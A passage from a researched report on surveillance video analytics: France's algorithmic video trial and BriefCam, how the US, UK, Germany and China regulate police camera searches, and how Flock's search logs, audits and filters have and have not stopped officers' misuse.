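The government had meanwhile found a quicker way to influence towns, by attaching a condition to camera grants. A 2021 instruction had encouraged towns to experiment with software that detects dangerous situations. In July 2022 the CNIL published its view that such systems need authorisation by law. The next year's instruction dropped the encouragement, and towns applying for state camera grants now had to certify that they didn't use such software. State support can cover up to 80% of a camera project's cost, so a false certificate could cost a town a lot of money.

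### The Olympic trial

Parliament had already passed one law of the kind that Nice lacked. The law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics allowed a trial of software that analysed live video at large sporting, recreational and cultural events especially exposed to terrorism or other serious threats to safety. The software could look only for situations on a fixed list. The law excluded biometric data and face recognition, and no alert could by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual. In *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), the Conseil constitutionnel, which checks laws against the constitution, upheld these provisions with reservations about how the authorities must apply them.

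The trial covered event detection, not person search. Re-finding an individual was not on the list, so an operator couldn't use the trial to follow someone by their red jacket, even though a jacket isn't biometric data.

Four organisations took part: the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the town of Cannes. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras, 50,000 of them on trains, but only a few dozen people to watch them. The Comité d'évaluation, an official committee that included members of parliament, assessed the results in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). Performance varied widely between operators and between the eight types of event.

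| What the software looked for | The committee's verdict on performance |
|---|---|
| People or vehicles in a closed area, movement in the wrong direction, dense crowds | Satisfactory overall |
| Sudden crowd movements | Still uncertain |
| Abandoned objects, firearms | Uneven |
| Fires, people who had fallen to the ground | Very unsatisfactory |

Even when the software worked, it seldom changed what the police did. The Comité d'évaluation describes the number of interventions that resulted from it as residual. The alerts were of limited use where many officers were already present, as they were during the Games, or where the operator had too few staff to respond. Alerts for intrusion and wrong-way movement were the most useful. The committee calls the overall benefit limited but real.

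The committee had trouble measuring missed events, because someone would have had to watch the same video and note what the software missed. It evaluated the trial over a fairly short period and looked mainly at one product, made by Wintics. These results are little help in judging how well software finds a person in recordings, which is a different task that allows more time for checking.

The committee concluded that the system, as designed and used in the trial, did not infringe civil liberties, though the public had not been told enough about it. It left politicians to decide whether to end the trial, extend it or make it permanent.

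#### From 2025 to 2030

The trial was due to end on 31 March 2025. *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée*, a report from the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, called for an extension. Parliament first tried to add one to a law on transport security. In April 2025 the Conseil constitutionnel struck it out because it had no connection, even indirect, with the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a later submission to the council.

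The government tried again to extend the trial, by two years, in a bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics, which France will host. *Amendement n° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025) would have deleted the article containing the extension, but it was rejected. In 2026 the government sought another extension through an amendment to RIPOST, a wide-ranging security bill. The amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, would replace the end date of 2027 with 31 December 2030.

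Parliament adopted that bill in July 2026. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026) reports that the Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of it on 14 August but struck down several provisions. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) lists algorithmic video surveillance first among the main measures adopted, so the trial almost certainly now runs until the end of 2030. By then, the measure, which parliament passed for one summer's Games, will have been law for more than seven years, with one interruption, even though an official evaluation found it of limited use.

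### After BriefCam

The interior ministry plans to replace BriefCam with its own program, Système V, which has been in development since April 2020. Système V does what BriefCam does, except recognise faces and number plates. In June 2025 the ministry told Saintoul that Système V was still in development and that a few police services were still using BriefCam. The gendarmerie had uninstalled BriefCam and had not reinstalled it, even after finally declaring it in October 2024.

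Leaving face recognition out of the program, as Système V does, is a firmer safeguard than forbidding officers to use it. But the CNIL found that this software, too, had been used before it was declared. The gendarmerie and the Paris police had been using it since 2021 and declared it only in late 2023. In February 2024 the inspectorates described it as being tested in seven units, but a test requires the same paperwork as regular use.

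Habits appear to have changed since then. When the police forensic service decided to buy Idemia's Augmented Vision, a French rival to BriefCam, it began the impact assessment before installing the software and left out face recognition.

The bigger change is that many more officers will be able to search. BriefCam had 57 working licences, and most investigators had never heard of it. The ministry intends Système V for every unit that investigates crime, and the inspectorates expect officers to use it far more for everyday offences. An officer will be able to log in from an ordinary desk instead of driving across the region with a hard disk. Each unit will see only its own data, which rules out a single national index. But the practical obstacles that kept the number of searches down will mostly disappear, leaving the magistrate's authorisation as the main limit. The law presumes that authorisation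 when an offence has just happened.

BriefCam is also still changing. Milestone Systems, which now runs the business, has promised a version by the end of 2026 that lets operators search video by describing what they want in ordinary language. It would work without an internet connection, so police could run it on computers that must stay offline. A French compliance declaration comes with a technical file that sets out a program's exact functions, so a police service that installed the new version would need to update the file before using the new search.

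## How have other governments limited its use?

French courts asked whether any law allowed software to analyse street video. Other countries leave the decision to different people, often at a different stage. In some American cities, elected councillors vote before the police can buy surveillance technology. British police write their own policies, which a court may later find inadequate. German regulators can order the police to delete data, but the police can challenge the order in court. China restricts how private companies use cameras and facial data but leaves its police largely free.

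| | Who decides | When | What they can refuse | Does it reach a search by clothing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US city ordinances | The city council | Before a purchase or a new use | The technology or the policy for using it | Yes, where the definition is broad |
| US state plate-reader laws | The state legislature | In advance, for every force | Long retention, some purposes, some sharing | Generally not |
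| United Kingdom | Each police force, then the courts | Before use, then after a legal challenge | Deployments without adequate rules | The camera code does, but its commissioner can't enforce it |
| Germany | Parliaments, then regulators and courts | In advance, then after a complaint or inspection | Processing without a sufficient legal basis | Depends on the state |
| China | Local government and the police | At installation | Private cameras in some places, unnecessary face recognition | The camera rules cover the footage, the face rules don't |

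### American cities and the vote before a purchase

More than 20 American cities and counties have passed surveillance ordinances, many based on a model the ACLU began promoting in 2016. San Francisco's ordinance is best known for banning face recognition, but most of it concerns other technology. A city department that wants a surveillance tool must publish an impact report and propose a policy for using it. The Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, is supposed to approve the policy only if the benefits outweigh the costs and the policy protects civil liberties. The department must then report each year how it used the tool, who it shared data with and what complaints it received.

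The ordinance covers software that processes visual information that can be linked to an individual, which includes appearance search even if the software doesn't look at faces. A new use of existing equipment also needs approval, so an update that let license plate cameras search for pedestrians should go back to the board. But somebody has to notice the update, and BriefCam's French customers received face recognition without requesting it.

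City councils can refuse surveillance tools, but they often approve ones that their own advisers oppose. In 2023 San Diego's privacy advisory board recommended against a network of streetlight cameras with plate readers, and the council approved it anyway. In March 2024 San Francisco's voters loosened their surveillance ordinance, so police can now use a new tool for up to a year before they bring a policy to the Board of Supervisors. By then, officers will rely on the tool, and the supervisors will find it harder to refuse.

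A council's refusal doesn't always stop the use of surveillance cameras either. Denver's council unanimously rejected an extension of the city's Flock contract in May 2025, but the mayor kept the cameras running through agreements too small to require a council vote.

#### Dallas

In 2026, the Dallas council dealt with cameras through the city budget. That August, the police were buying more AI-equipped cameras, which can detect crowds. The cameras also come with face recognition, but a police representative said the department did not plan to use it (Wood, 2026, *Dallas police expand AI camera presence, say they won't use facial recognition*).

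Such a promise is a weak safeguard, because the department can change its plans without buying anything. The CNIL rejected a similar arrangement for BriefCam in France. The Dallas promise also covers only faces, so it would not stop an officer from searching for someone by their coat and backpack if the software allowed that.

Two weeks later, some council members proposed an amendment to end funding for the city's Flock cameras. The day before the council considered it, the police announced that they would stop using more than 300 of the cameras (Cardona, 2026, *Dallas Police Department to stop using more than 300 of its Flock cameras*). All but three members then rejected the amendment in a nonbinding vote (Cardona, 2026, *Majority of Dallas City Council indicates support for keeping Flock cameras*).

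In *Dallas City Council rejects proposal to end Flock camera funding*, Brown (2026) reports that 300 cameras were at stake in the vote, about as many as the police had just agreed to give up. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the threat of losing the money influenced the police. If it did, the amendment's supporters got part of what they wanted despite losing the vote, though the police can reverse their decision.

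#### Searches that somebody else runs

Because a city's rules apply to its own agencies, police can sometimes avoid them by letting someone else do the search. In 2022 New Orleans limited police use of face recognition to certain violent crimes and required trained examiners at a state facility to oversee it. But from 2023, a non-profit called Project NOLA ran its own face recognition on about 200 cameras that residents and businesses had installed on private property. Officers with the group's app got an alert with a location whenever a camera detected someone on a wanted list.

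The Marshall Project, summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that the alerts contributed to dozens of arrests. Supporters credit the network with helping to reduce crime. The city's chief public defender, Danny Engelberg, objected that a private operator leaves defence lawyers with no way to hold anyone accountable. The ordinance had not stopped the alerts, but the Post's investigation led the police to say, shortly before the article was published, that they would suspend them.

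Police in San Francisco and Austin got around their cities' limits on face searches by asking neighbouring forces to run them. The same gap would exist for searches by clothing, since a shopping centre needs no council approval to run appearance search on its own cameras and could give police the results. To close this gap, an ordinance would have to cover results that police receive from others as well as equipment they own.

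### American states and licence plates

State laws on plate readers set limits for every police force in the state and don't require a council to approve each purchase.

New Hampshire has the strictest retention limit. Its police must delete a license plate record within three minutes unless it leads to an arrest or a similar result, or matches a list of wanted vehicles. This rules out searches of past journeys because almost no records remain. It is also the most dependable of these limits, since officers can't misuse deleted records.

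Virginia's law, in force since July 2025, lets police keep records of cars' movements for 21 days. Norfolk's police could search 30 days of records when two drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued, and the legislature shortened that period before a court had ruled. The law also limits searches to purposes such as investigating a crime on reasonable suspicion, finding a missing person or locating a stolen car. It restricts sharing with forces outside the state and requires agencies to report how they use the system. A request to list cars that visit several shops, with no crime under investigation, would be hard to justify under these rules.

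Other states mainly restrict the sharing of plate data. California bars its public agencies from giving the data to federal or out-of-state agencies, and in October 2025 its attorney general sued the city of El Cajon for doing so. Illinois forbids sharing the data to enforce other states' abortion laws or federal immigration law. The Texas sheriff's nationwide search for a woman who had had an abortion still included Illinois cameras. In August 2025, an official audit found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data, and the city of Evanston ended its Flock contract within days.

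Evanston is good evidence that a state law can have an effect, but an audit was needed to produce it. The law had been in force for more than a year and a half, and it did not prevent either disclosure.

Legislatures wrote these laws for cameras that read plates, before the cameras could do more, so the laws do little about searches for people on foot. Virginia's definition covers cameras that turn pictures of plates or vehicles into computer-readable data, and California's covers databases of plates. A search for a "person on skateboard" uses no plate or vehicle data. If the same Flock camera photographs a car and a pedestrian, the state may require police to delete the car's record after 21 days but set no limit for the pedestrian's.

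### The United Kingdom and police discretion

British police could start using live face recognition without anyone's permission. South Wales Police tested it from 2017, comparing the faces of passers-by with a watch list and deleting those that didn't match. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued because he believed the cameras had scanned his face twice, once while he was Christmas shopping and once at a protest outside an arms fair.

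In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled in Bridges's favour on three points. The force's policies left too much to individual officers, who could decide whom to put on a watch list and where to use the cameras. Its impact assessment wrongly assumed that the facial recognition system did not infringe privacy rights. The force had also never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software worked less well for women or ethnic minorities.

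But the judges did not ban the technology. They rejected Bridges's argument that its use on those two occasions was disproportionate, and a force could meet their main objection by writing a better policy. The ruling led to clearer rules, including national guidance for police in 2022, and the use of live face recognition grew under them. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police alone scanned more than three million faces in London.

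The case concerned faces, but the court's two questions also fit appearance search well. A police force that searches a town's recordings for a red jacket still has to choose whom to look for and which cameras to search. It is less certain that a court would require equally precise rules, because the judges gave weight to how sensitive biometric data is.

#### A code without an enforcer

England and Wales have had a surveillance camera code since 2013. It covers systems that record images in public and the software that processes them, so it applies to searching for a person by clothing. Its 12 principles include having a specified purpose, keeping images no longer than necessary and restricting access to them. Police and local councils must take the code into account, and a court may consider a failure to do so. Shops and other private operators can adopt it voluntarily.

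The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner promotes the code but can't inspect a police force against its will, fine it or order it to switch off a system. In practice the police decide whether they comply. The trial of software that picks out suspicious car journeys went ahead under the same arrangement.

#### The planned law

The government opened a consultation on "facial recognition and similar technologies" on 4 December 2025. Ministers asked whether a new law should also cover inferential and object recognition tools, according to Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025). Inferential tools estimate something about a person, such as an emotion or an intention. Object recognition tools find objects, which could include a jacket or a backpack.

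The three categories don't fit appearance search neatly. A search for the words "red jacket" belongs with object recognition. A search that uses whole-person embeddings could count as biometric or as object recognition, so a vendor could choose the label with the lighter rules. JUSTICE (2026), a legal charity, asked for a law based on what a tool does, covering any tool that police use to identify, classify, match, monitor or profile people. Appearance search matches people, so such a law would cover it whatever features it used, and would also cover the search for suspicious journeys.

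Besides restraining the use of these technologies, the government wanted a framework that would allow it "at significantly greater scale", as the Home Office said in its statement on the consultation. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) promised a response within 12 weeks of the closing date in February, but the response took nearly nine months.

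The government responded on 4 November 2026 with the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), which commits it to a statutory framework for police and other public bodies, including specific powers and duties for those who use the technology. A new independent body would replace several existing ones, monitor compliance and enforce standards. The government also wants to support police in adopting "emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies", a phrase broad enough to include person search.

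The plan goes further than the consultation by also addressing private use. In *Two cameras, two rules*, Page had criticised the government for proposing rules only for law enforcement, when a shop's face recognition can scan the same street. In its response to the consultation, the government promises measures to keep police and private practice consistent, and the commissioner expects a code of practice for businesses.

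William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan on 17 November. *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists questions the plan leaves open: how the law will define necessity and proportionality, who will judge whether a particular use is acceptable, and how the rules will be enforced on businesses. Webster considers it essential that Parliament be able to add further technologies later.

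That power would help with products nobody has thought of yet. But ministers could also use it as a reason to leave appearance search out of the bill, since Parliament could add it later. The government had not yet introduced its Police Reform Bill in Parliament when Webster commented. Until the bill becomes law, a British police force can buy software that searches by clothing under the existing general rules, and the new body can't refuse it.

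### Germany and the Hamburg face database

In July 2017, riots broke out in Hamburg during the G20 summit. The police collected about 100 terabytes of pictures and video and loaded 17 terabytes into Videmo 360, a program that finds every face in the footage and computes a template, or face embedding, for each one. The process took eight weeks.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner, the HmbBfDI, described the database when ordering its deletion. By August 2018 it drew on 31,637 files, according to the commissioner's *Einsatz der Gesichtserkennungssoftware „Videmo 360“ durch die Polizei Hamburg* (2018). Some were footage from eight suburban railway stations, in most cases covering several days, which the special police unit loaded without anyone looking through it first. Other files came from members of the public, who uploaded 14,334 to a police website. Officers discarded more than 4,500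 of these as irrelevant, including some that were pornographic. Files could go into the database if they came from roughly the right place and time, even if they didn't show a crime.

An officer who saw someone apparently committing an offence could ask the prosecutor's office for permission to search. If the office agreed, the software compared the person's face with every template and listed the matches in about ten minutes. As with Avigilon's software, the officer used confirmed matches to search again, and could end up with more than 2,000 pictures of one person. But Videmo 360 analysed only faces, not clothing or gait.

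The police wanted to learn what suspects had done before and after an offence, whether they had committed other offences, and sometimes who they were. The police reported linking several suspects to further offences. By late 2018 they had identified four unknown people by name.

#### The order and the answer

In December 2018, the commissioner at the time, Johannes Caspar, ordered the police to delete the templates but let them keep the video. He objected that most people in the database had only taken a train or attended a demonstration. The templates made it possible to reconstruct their movements and contacts, which nobody could have done by watching the footage. In his view, such a serious intrusion needed a specific law that named the crimes, the material and the period covered, and required a judge's approval. The police relied on section 48 of the federal data protection act, which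 allows them to process biometric data where "strictly necessary" but includes none of these requirements.

Hamburg's interior authority sued, and in October 2019 the Verwaltungsgericht Hamburg (2019), the city's administrative court, cancelled the commissioner's order. It held that he could act only against what the police were doing, and that he had based his order on what they might do. It accepted that the software was strictly necessary, because going through the material by hand would have taken years. It also held that a regulator may not set aside an act of parliament for being too vague.

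The last point is the strongest, since a regulator who could disregard statutes would have a great deal of power. The first is less convincing, because part of the intrusion had already happened when the police computed templates of thousands of uninvolved people. The reasoning about necessity is also a little circular. The more footage police collect, the longer it takes to watch, and the easier it becomes to justify software that processes everybody in it.

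The court also learned that the police had never drawn up the formal order that normally sets out a database's purpose and limits. A senior prosecutor said he had told them to use it only for moderately serious and serious crimes, but he had not put that in writing.

#### How it ended

The police deleted the database while the commissioner was seeking permission to appeal. They told him in May 2020 that they no longer needed it for the G20 investigations. Identity Week's *Hamburg deletes facial database for G20* reports that he also had serious concerns about how they had logged access to it.

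The higher court later allowed the appeal, but by then there was nothing left to delete. It closed the case in May 2023, which made the 2019 judgment ineffective, as the HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2023* (2024) explains. The interior authority had to pay the costs because the court considered the authority's new claim inadmissible. The costs order was not a finding that the database had been illegal, and the case ended without a final ruling on whether the police had been entitled to measure the faces of the people in it.

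The regulator therefore had less power than it seemed to. The police kept using the templates for well over a year after the order and deleted them when it suited the investigation. Caspar's general argument had more success in the Federal Constitutional Court, which in February 2023 struck down provisions in Hamburg and Hesse on automated analysis of police data because the legislatures had not set sufficient conditions for such an intrusion. The ruling did not concern video, but it gives state parliaments a strong reason to write detailed laws.

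#### Laws that allow tracking

Several states are now writing such laws, some of which allow more than what police did in Hamburg. Older laws mostly cover filming. For example, the federal police act, reproduced in TU Chemnitz's *Synopse Videoüberwachung/Einsatz technischer Mittel im Bundes- und Landespolizeirecht*, allows recording at certain public events if facts point to a considerable danger. The newer laws and bills also cover what software may do with the images.

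Saxony's rules let software look for movements such as stabbing or scuffling, without analysing faces or ethnic features, according to Medienservice Sachsen, the state government's press service. Live biometric matching requires a specific search and a judge's approval. Hesse has been testing AI video analysis around Frankfurt's main station and planned to add weapon recognition, Euro Security's *AI-supported video analysis* reports. Lower Saxony's parliament held a hearing in February on a bill from the conservative CDU to bring AI into video surveillance and searches for wanted people (Landtag Niedersachsen, 2026).

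Thuringia's bill comes closest to live cross-camera search. Software that detects behaviour that may point to danger or a crime could automatically follow the people involved across other cameras in public spaces. Digitalcourage (2026), a digital-rights group that opposes the bill, calls this provision especially problematic.

In Hamburg, an officer chose the suspect and a prosecutor approved the search. Under the Thuringian bill, software would make the initial selection. It could flag two friends play-fighting outside a station, and cameras might then track them through the town before an officer had checked the footage. A rule like Saxony's, which requires a judge's approval only for biometric matching, would not necessarily prevent this, because the software could track them by their clothing instead of biometric features.

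With these laws, legislatures at least decided in public to allow a practice that Hamburg's police had adopted on their own. The laws also make the practice harder to challenge, because a regulator can no longer object that no legislature approved it.

### China and its private operators

China issued two sets of national rules in 2025, and both are stricter with businesses than with the police.

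The State Council's regulations on public security video systems took effect on 1 April. They ban cameras in places such as hotel rooms, dormitories, toilets and changing rooms. Operators must register a system with the local police within 30 days of starting to use it, protect the footage and keep a record of who views it. They must also cooperate when the police or other state bodies lawfully request video.

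In China, the operator must keep footage for at least 30 days, then delete it once it has served its purpose. Virginia, by contrast, sets a maximum of 21 days. The Chinese rule ensures that police investigating last week's events will have footage to search, and they can use the register to find the cameras.

The second set, from the national internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, covers face recognition and took effect on 1 June. Before using it, a business must have a specific purpose and a real need, and must assess the risks. If the business relies on consent, people must give that consent separately and be able to withdraw it. A business generally can't make face recognition the only way to prove who someone is. Once it holds the face data of 100,000 people, it must register with the authorities. In public places, face recognition equipment must be necessary for public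 security and marked with a sign.

Guo Bing, a law lecturer in Hangzhou, had already won such a dispute. He bought an annual pass to a safari park that used fingerprints at the gate. When the park told its members to register their faces in 2019, he sued. By April 2021 the courts had ordered the park to delete his facial data and fingerprints and to pay him 1,038 yuan, about $160. They relied mostly on his contract and did not rule against face recognition itself. The 2025 rules would give someone in his position a clearer right to enter without it.

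Guo could refuse because the park needed his consent, but China's 2021 privacy law lets state bodies process personal data without consent for their legal duties. The 2025 rules also expressly allow cameras for purposes that include public security. Chinese police approve their own investigative searches, while American or German police would often need a judge's approval. The rules therefore limit how many private companies hold collections of faces but do little to restrict how the police use their own.

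The face rules apply only to technology that uses facial information to recognise individuals, so they would not cover a shopping centre that searched for customers by coat and build. The general privacy law and the camera regulations would still apply. The police supervise the camera regulations, so a visitor to the safari park who wanted the supervisor to review a police search of the video from its gate would have to ask the police.

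## What limits do operators and vendors set, and do they hold?

Where the law leaves the details to the police, department rules and software settings limit searches. Some of these limits prevent a search. For example, no officer can search last month's data if the department has deleted it. Others only record the search or remind the officer of the rules, and they work only if somebody reads the record and acts on it.

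The best evidence is about Flock, because outsiders have used public-records laws to obtain its customers' search logs. The website Have I Been Flocked, where drivers can check whether police have looked up their plates, has collected logs of 312 million searches. Person searches appear in such logs too, but the studies and misuse cases so far mostly concern vehicles.

| Control | What it does | Main weakness |
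|---|---|---|
| Logins for chosen staff | Prevents searches by everyone else | Most known offenders had a login |
| Short retention | Prevents searches of older data | Officers can still follow someone day by day |
| Functions left out | Prevents that kind of search | The vendor can add them later |
| Limits on sharing | Prevents some searches by outside agencies | Some depend on an honest reason |
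| Blocked search terms | Prevents searches that use those words | Officers can choose other words |
| Required reason or case number | Records a purpose | Officers can type anything plausible |
| Audit log | Records the search | Often nobody reads it |
| Transparency page | Publishes part of the record | It omits names and plates |
| On-screen warning | Reminds the officer of the rules | Officers can click past it |

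### Who can log in

Under role-based access, each user gets only the functions their job requires. On Flock, agency leaders choose which officers get a login, according to a Washington Post investigation that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). Those officers can then search for a plate number without a warrant.

Requiring an account keeps most outsiders out, provided someone closes old accounts. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) describes a former sheriff's office employee in Effingham County, Georgia, who moved to a prosecutor's office. State investigators say he then used the sheriff's Flock system more than 60 times in three weeks. In August 2026, Flock began requiring multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. This protects against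 stolen passwords but not against a former employee whose account is still open.

Access rules also don't stop a person who has a proper login and a bad motive. The most direct remedy is to have fewer users. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* reports that Milwaukee's police withdrew most officers' access to Flock after one officer allegedly tracked his partner and one of the partner's exes. If the officers who lost access could do their jobs without Flock, the department had given out too many logins.

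### Giving a reason

When officers run a search, Flock's software asks for a reason, a case number or both. For years, officers could type anything as the reason. An advocacy group in Joplin, Missouri, obtained the city's log and found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason, such as "drugs", and that officers had linked fewer than 3% to a criminal case. *Cops Are Looking Stuff Up On Flock* (Tsui, 2026) reports entries such as "LMAO" and "WEIRD KID".

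Requiring officers to enter a reason for each search also does little to restrain those who answer honestly, unless someone is prepared to reject some reasons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, analysed millions of logged searches and found police checking job applicants and looking into noise complaints. In Buford, Georgia, school police ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether pupils lived in the district. These made up more than half of all their searches, and some covered over 5,800 camera networks across the country. The officers said openly what they were doing, and the school system defended it.

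In June 2025 Flock introduced a software filter meant to block searches whose stated purpose was illegal in the state that owned the cameras, such as an abortion inquiry using Illinois data. According to the ACLU's *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*, officers soon found that they could type "investigation" or even "hehehe" instead. Flock later replaced the text box with a menu, but a dishonest officer can choose an acceptable answer from it. An agreement between Flock and the Oregon senator Ron Wyden has the same weakness, as the ACLU of Oregon points out, because it relies on filtering searches by what officers enter in the log.

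#### The Texas abortion case

The Texas search for a woman who had ended her pregnancy shows how hard it is to classify a search's purpose, even with police reports as well as a log entry. The woman's partner, whom 404 Media describes as abusive, had called the sheriff's office. Deputies discussed the legal position, and one of the police reports 404 Media obtained says the district attorney's office told them the state could not charge her for taking the pill.

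The officer who ran the Flock search gave a different purpose. He wrote that the call had not made sense, that he had begun to fear the caller had hurt the woman, and that he wanted to find her and her children. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told customers that her family had been worried about her. None of the police reports that 404 Media obtained mentions any concern from her family, and the sheriff's office has refused to release the body-camera footage.

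The deputies could have been both investigating the woman and worried about her. An officer who believed the search was for her safety could honestly have entered "welfare check" as the reason, and a filter for abortion searches would not have blocked it. In Menasha, Wisconsin, an officer entered "welfare" as the reason for searches of his then-girlfriend's car. Investigators say he was checking whether she had visited an abortion clinic. He has pleaded not guilty to misconduct.

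#### Case numbers

A case number is harder to invent than a reason for a search. Flock made case numbers an optional requirement in July 2025, and Langley (2026) announced in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that all police searches would need one by the end of 2026. Officers can skip the case number in an emergency, but the software flags the search for review.

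Langley's announcement does not say whether the software will check the case number against the department's records. If it doesn't, a detective who wants to follow an ex-wife can enter the case number of any burglary they are working on. A supervisor could still use the number to open the burglary file and see that her car had nothing to do with it. Jay Stanley of the ACLU supports the requirement because it makes lying harder, but expects it to help only departments that are "well-managed enough to care".

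### What outsiders found in the logs

EFF also searched the reason field for words referring to Roma people. Between June 2024 and October 2025, more than 80 agencies ran hundreds of searches with terms that included a slur for Roma, often without mentioning a crime. Police in Grand Prairie, Texas, used the slur six times with a Flock feature that finds vehicles travelling together. EFF found about 400 more searches that referred to Travellers, mostly Irish Travellers.

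Some of these searches may have been justified despite the wording of the entries. Police in Palos Heights, Illinois, said their searches, about two dozen in all, concerned one suspected contracting fraud, and acknowledged that the wording was inappropriate. Police in Irvine, California, were investigating organised thefts. The Fairfax County police in Virginia, who ran more than 150 searches, defended their entries as labels already attached to other agencies' cases. But such a label can spread suspicion from a few suspects to an ethnic group.

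The study is stronger evidence about how agencies supervise searches. When the sheriff's office in Lake County, Illinois, searched for a pickup truck with the slur in the reason field, it queried 1,233 networks. As far as EFF could tell, no agency whose cameras were searched in this way had objected to any of the entries. Several departments acted only after EFF wrote to them.

Evidence of the loitering searches comes from similar records. The figure of 1,200 is uncertain because Corvin's article gives it once as a number of logs and once as a number of cameras. All these studies also depend on what officers chose to write. They miss a loitering search if the officer typed "investigation" instead, so they can't measure how common such searches are.

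### Who reads the logs

According to EFF, other agencies commonly search a single city's cameras hundreds of thousands of times a month. If a reviewer spent ten seconds on each of 200,000 searches, the work would take about 556 hours, or three or four people working full time, and ten seconds is hardly enough to open a case file. A small town won't hire that many reviewers. It can check its own officers' searches, which are far fewer, but some departments fail to do even that. The Institute for Justice (2026), which represents the drivers suing Norfolk, says the city has too few staff to audit searches properly.

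Thirteen states require police to audit their use of plate readers. Elsewhere, departments largely decide for themselves whether to audit, and the person reading the log may be the officer's friend, a subordinate or someone misusing the system themselves. In Milwaukee, an internal-affairs detective investigated a colleague's misuse of Flock. Prosecutors later charged the detective with misconduct, alleging that he had himself used Flock to follow someone.

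### Officers who followed their partners

In August 2026, the Post counted at least 50 law-enforcement officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers. Forty-six of the cases involved Flock's system, and the rest involved competitors' products. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet.

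One of the women was Marci Bakely, of Jefferson, Georgia. Her former boyfriend, a police chief in a nearby town, kept texting her about where she had been. She bought a hidden-camera detector and had a mechanic look for a tracker on her car. In July 2024 the chief told her that he had used a Flock camera and promised not to look again. She later found her plate on Have I Been Flocked. The chief had searched for her car and her teenage daughter's about 600 times over roughly 13 months, often between midnight and 4 a.m.

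Flock's software had logged all 600 searches, but the department's own chief was running them. A judge denied Bakely a restraining order because she could not prove that the abuse was continuing, and she had no access to current records that might have proved it. State agents arrested the chief in November 2025, and he died before a trial. In a talk the following April, Langley cited an unnamed case that closely resembles this one as evidence that the safeguards work, because investigators had used the logs. The logs did help investigators build a case, but they had not protected anyone for more than a year before that.

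Several other cases came to light by chance or through the victims. In Milwaukee, the people being tracked used the same website to find nearly 180 searches. 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People* reports that an officer in Orange City, Florida, looked up his ex-girlfriend's plate at least 69 times and her parents' plates at least 39 times, and that a colleague noticed. The Marshall Project (2026) reports that a San Francisco officer came under investigation for using Flock to look for his wife's stolen car after he posted a picture of it on social media.

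David Ulevitch, a partner at one of Flock's investors, calls the number of cases "infinitesimally small". The 46 cases amount to about one for every 3,000 of Flock's 140,000 active users. But this counts only officers who were caught, and a department that never checks its log will rarely catch anyone. The results after more departments started checking suggest that the true number is a good deal higher.

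### Software that looks for misuse

In April 2026 Flock launched Audit Assistance, which scans an agency's searches and alerts its administrators to unusual ones. AugustaCEO's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance* (2026) calls earlier auditing "manual, tedious, and reactive". The software looks for signs such as repeated searches for one vehicle or searches by off-duty officers. The Georgia police chief's searches would have been an obvious match.

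By August, Flock said more than a third of its customers had adopted the tool. Savannah's police dismissed six employees after the tool flagged their searches, and a department in Albany, Georgia, dismissed five. Other Georgia agencies made arrests after auditing their own systems, and DeKalb County's police suspended eight employees. Croft counts dozens of similar cases in the state. The Post had found about 50 nationwide over several years, so its total was probably low because few departments had looked.

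This is the best evidence that reading the logs has an effect. But as the ACLU points out, nobody outside Flock has evaluated the tool, so it could be catching 95% of offenders or 5%. Because it compares searches with the agency's typical use, it is good at finding one officer who behaves differently from colleagues, but it may miss a bad practice that the whole department shares. In Buford, for example, the typical search was a check on where a pupil lived.

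Flock has told all its police customers to adopt the tool by the end of 2026. It will also automatically suspend a user's access when their searches meet certain criteria, until an administrator reviews the searches. The system can then interrupt misuse as well as record it, though usually after the first few searches. The review won't help if the administrator is the offender, as a police chief might be.

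### Blocked words and missing functions

According to *Understanding Flock's Testing and Development Program* (Thomas, 2026), a company post from April, Flock's plain-language search, FreeForm, returns no results for racial slurs, sexual innuendo or people's names. If a search might touch on free speech, religion or assembly, FreeForm warns the officer that a superior will see it if they go ahead. But the post also says that a search for "Star of David" should return nothing, so it is unclear which religious terms the software blocks and which only trigger the warning.

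In July, 404 Media reported person searches that specified the target's race or signs of political affiliation. Flock denied that anyone could search by race, ethnicity, religion or nationality, according to Jalopnik. WIRED's reconstruction, which TechRadar summarised in September, found that terms related to race, ethnicity and religion were blocked.

Some blocks therefore existed at least three months before 404 Media's article. But officers may have run the searches before Flock introduced the blocks, so this doesn't prove that the blocks failed. The April post also mentions only racial slurs, so Flock may have added ordinary words for race later. A log entry also doesn't show that a search returned results. Thomas says that a Flock employee's test search for "Star of David" appears in the log of Dunwoody, Georgia, although the software blocked it. To settle whether the blocks failed,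 Flock would have to publish when it introduced each block, and the date and number of results of each search.

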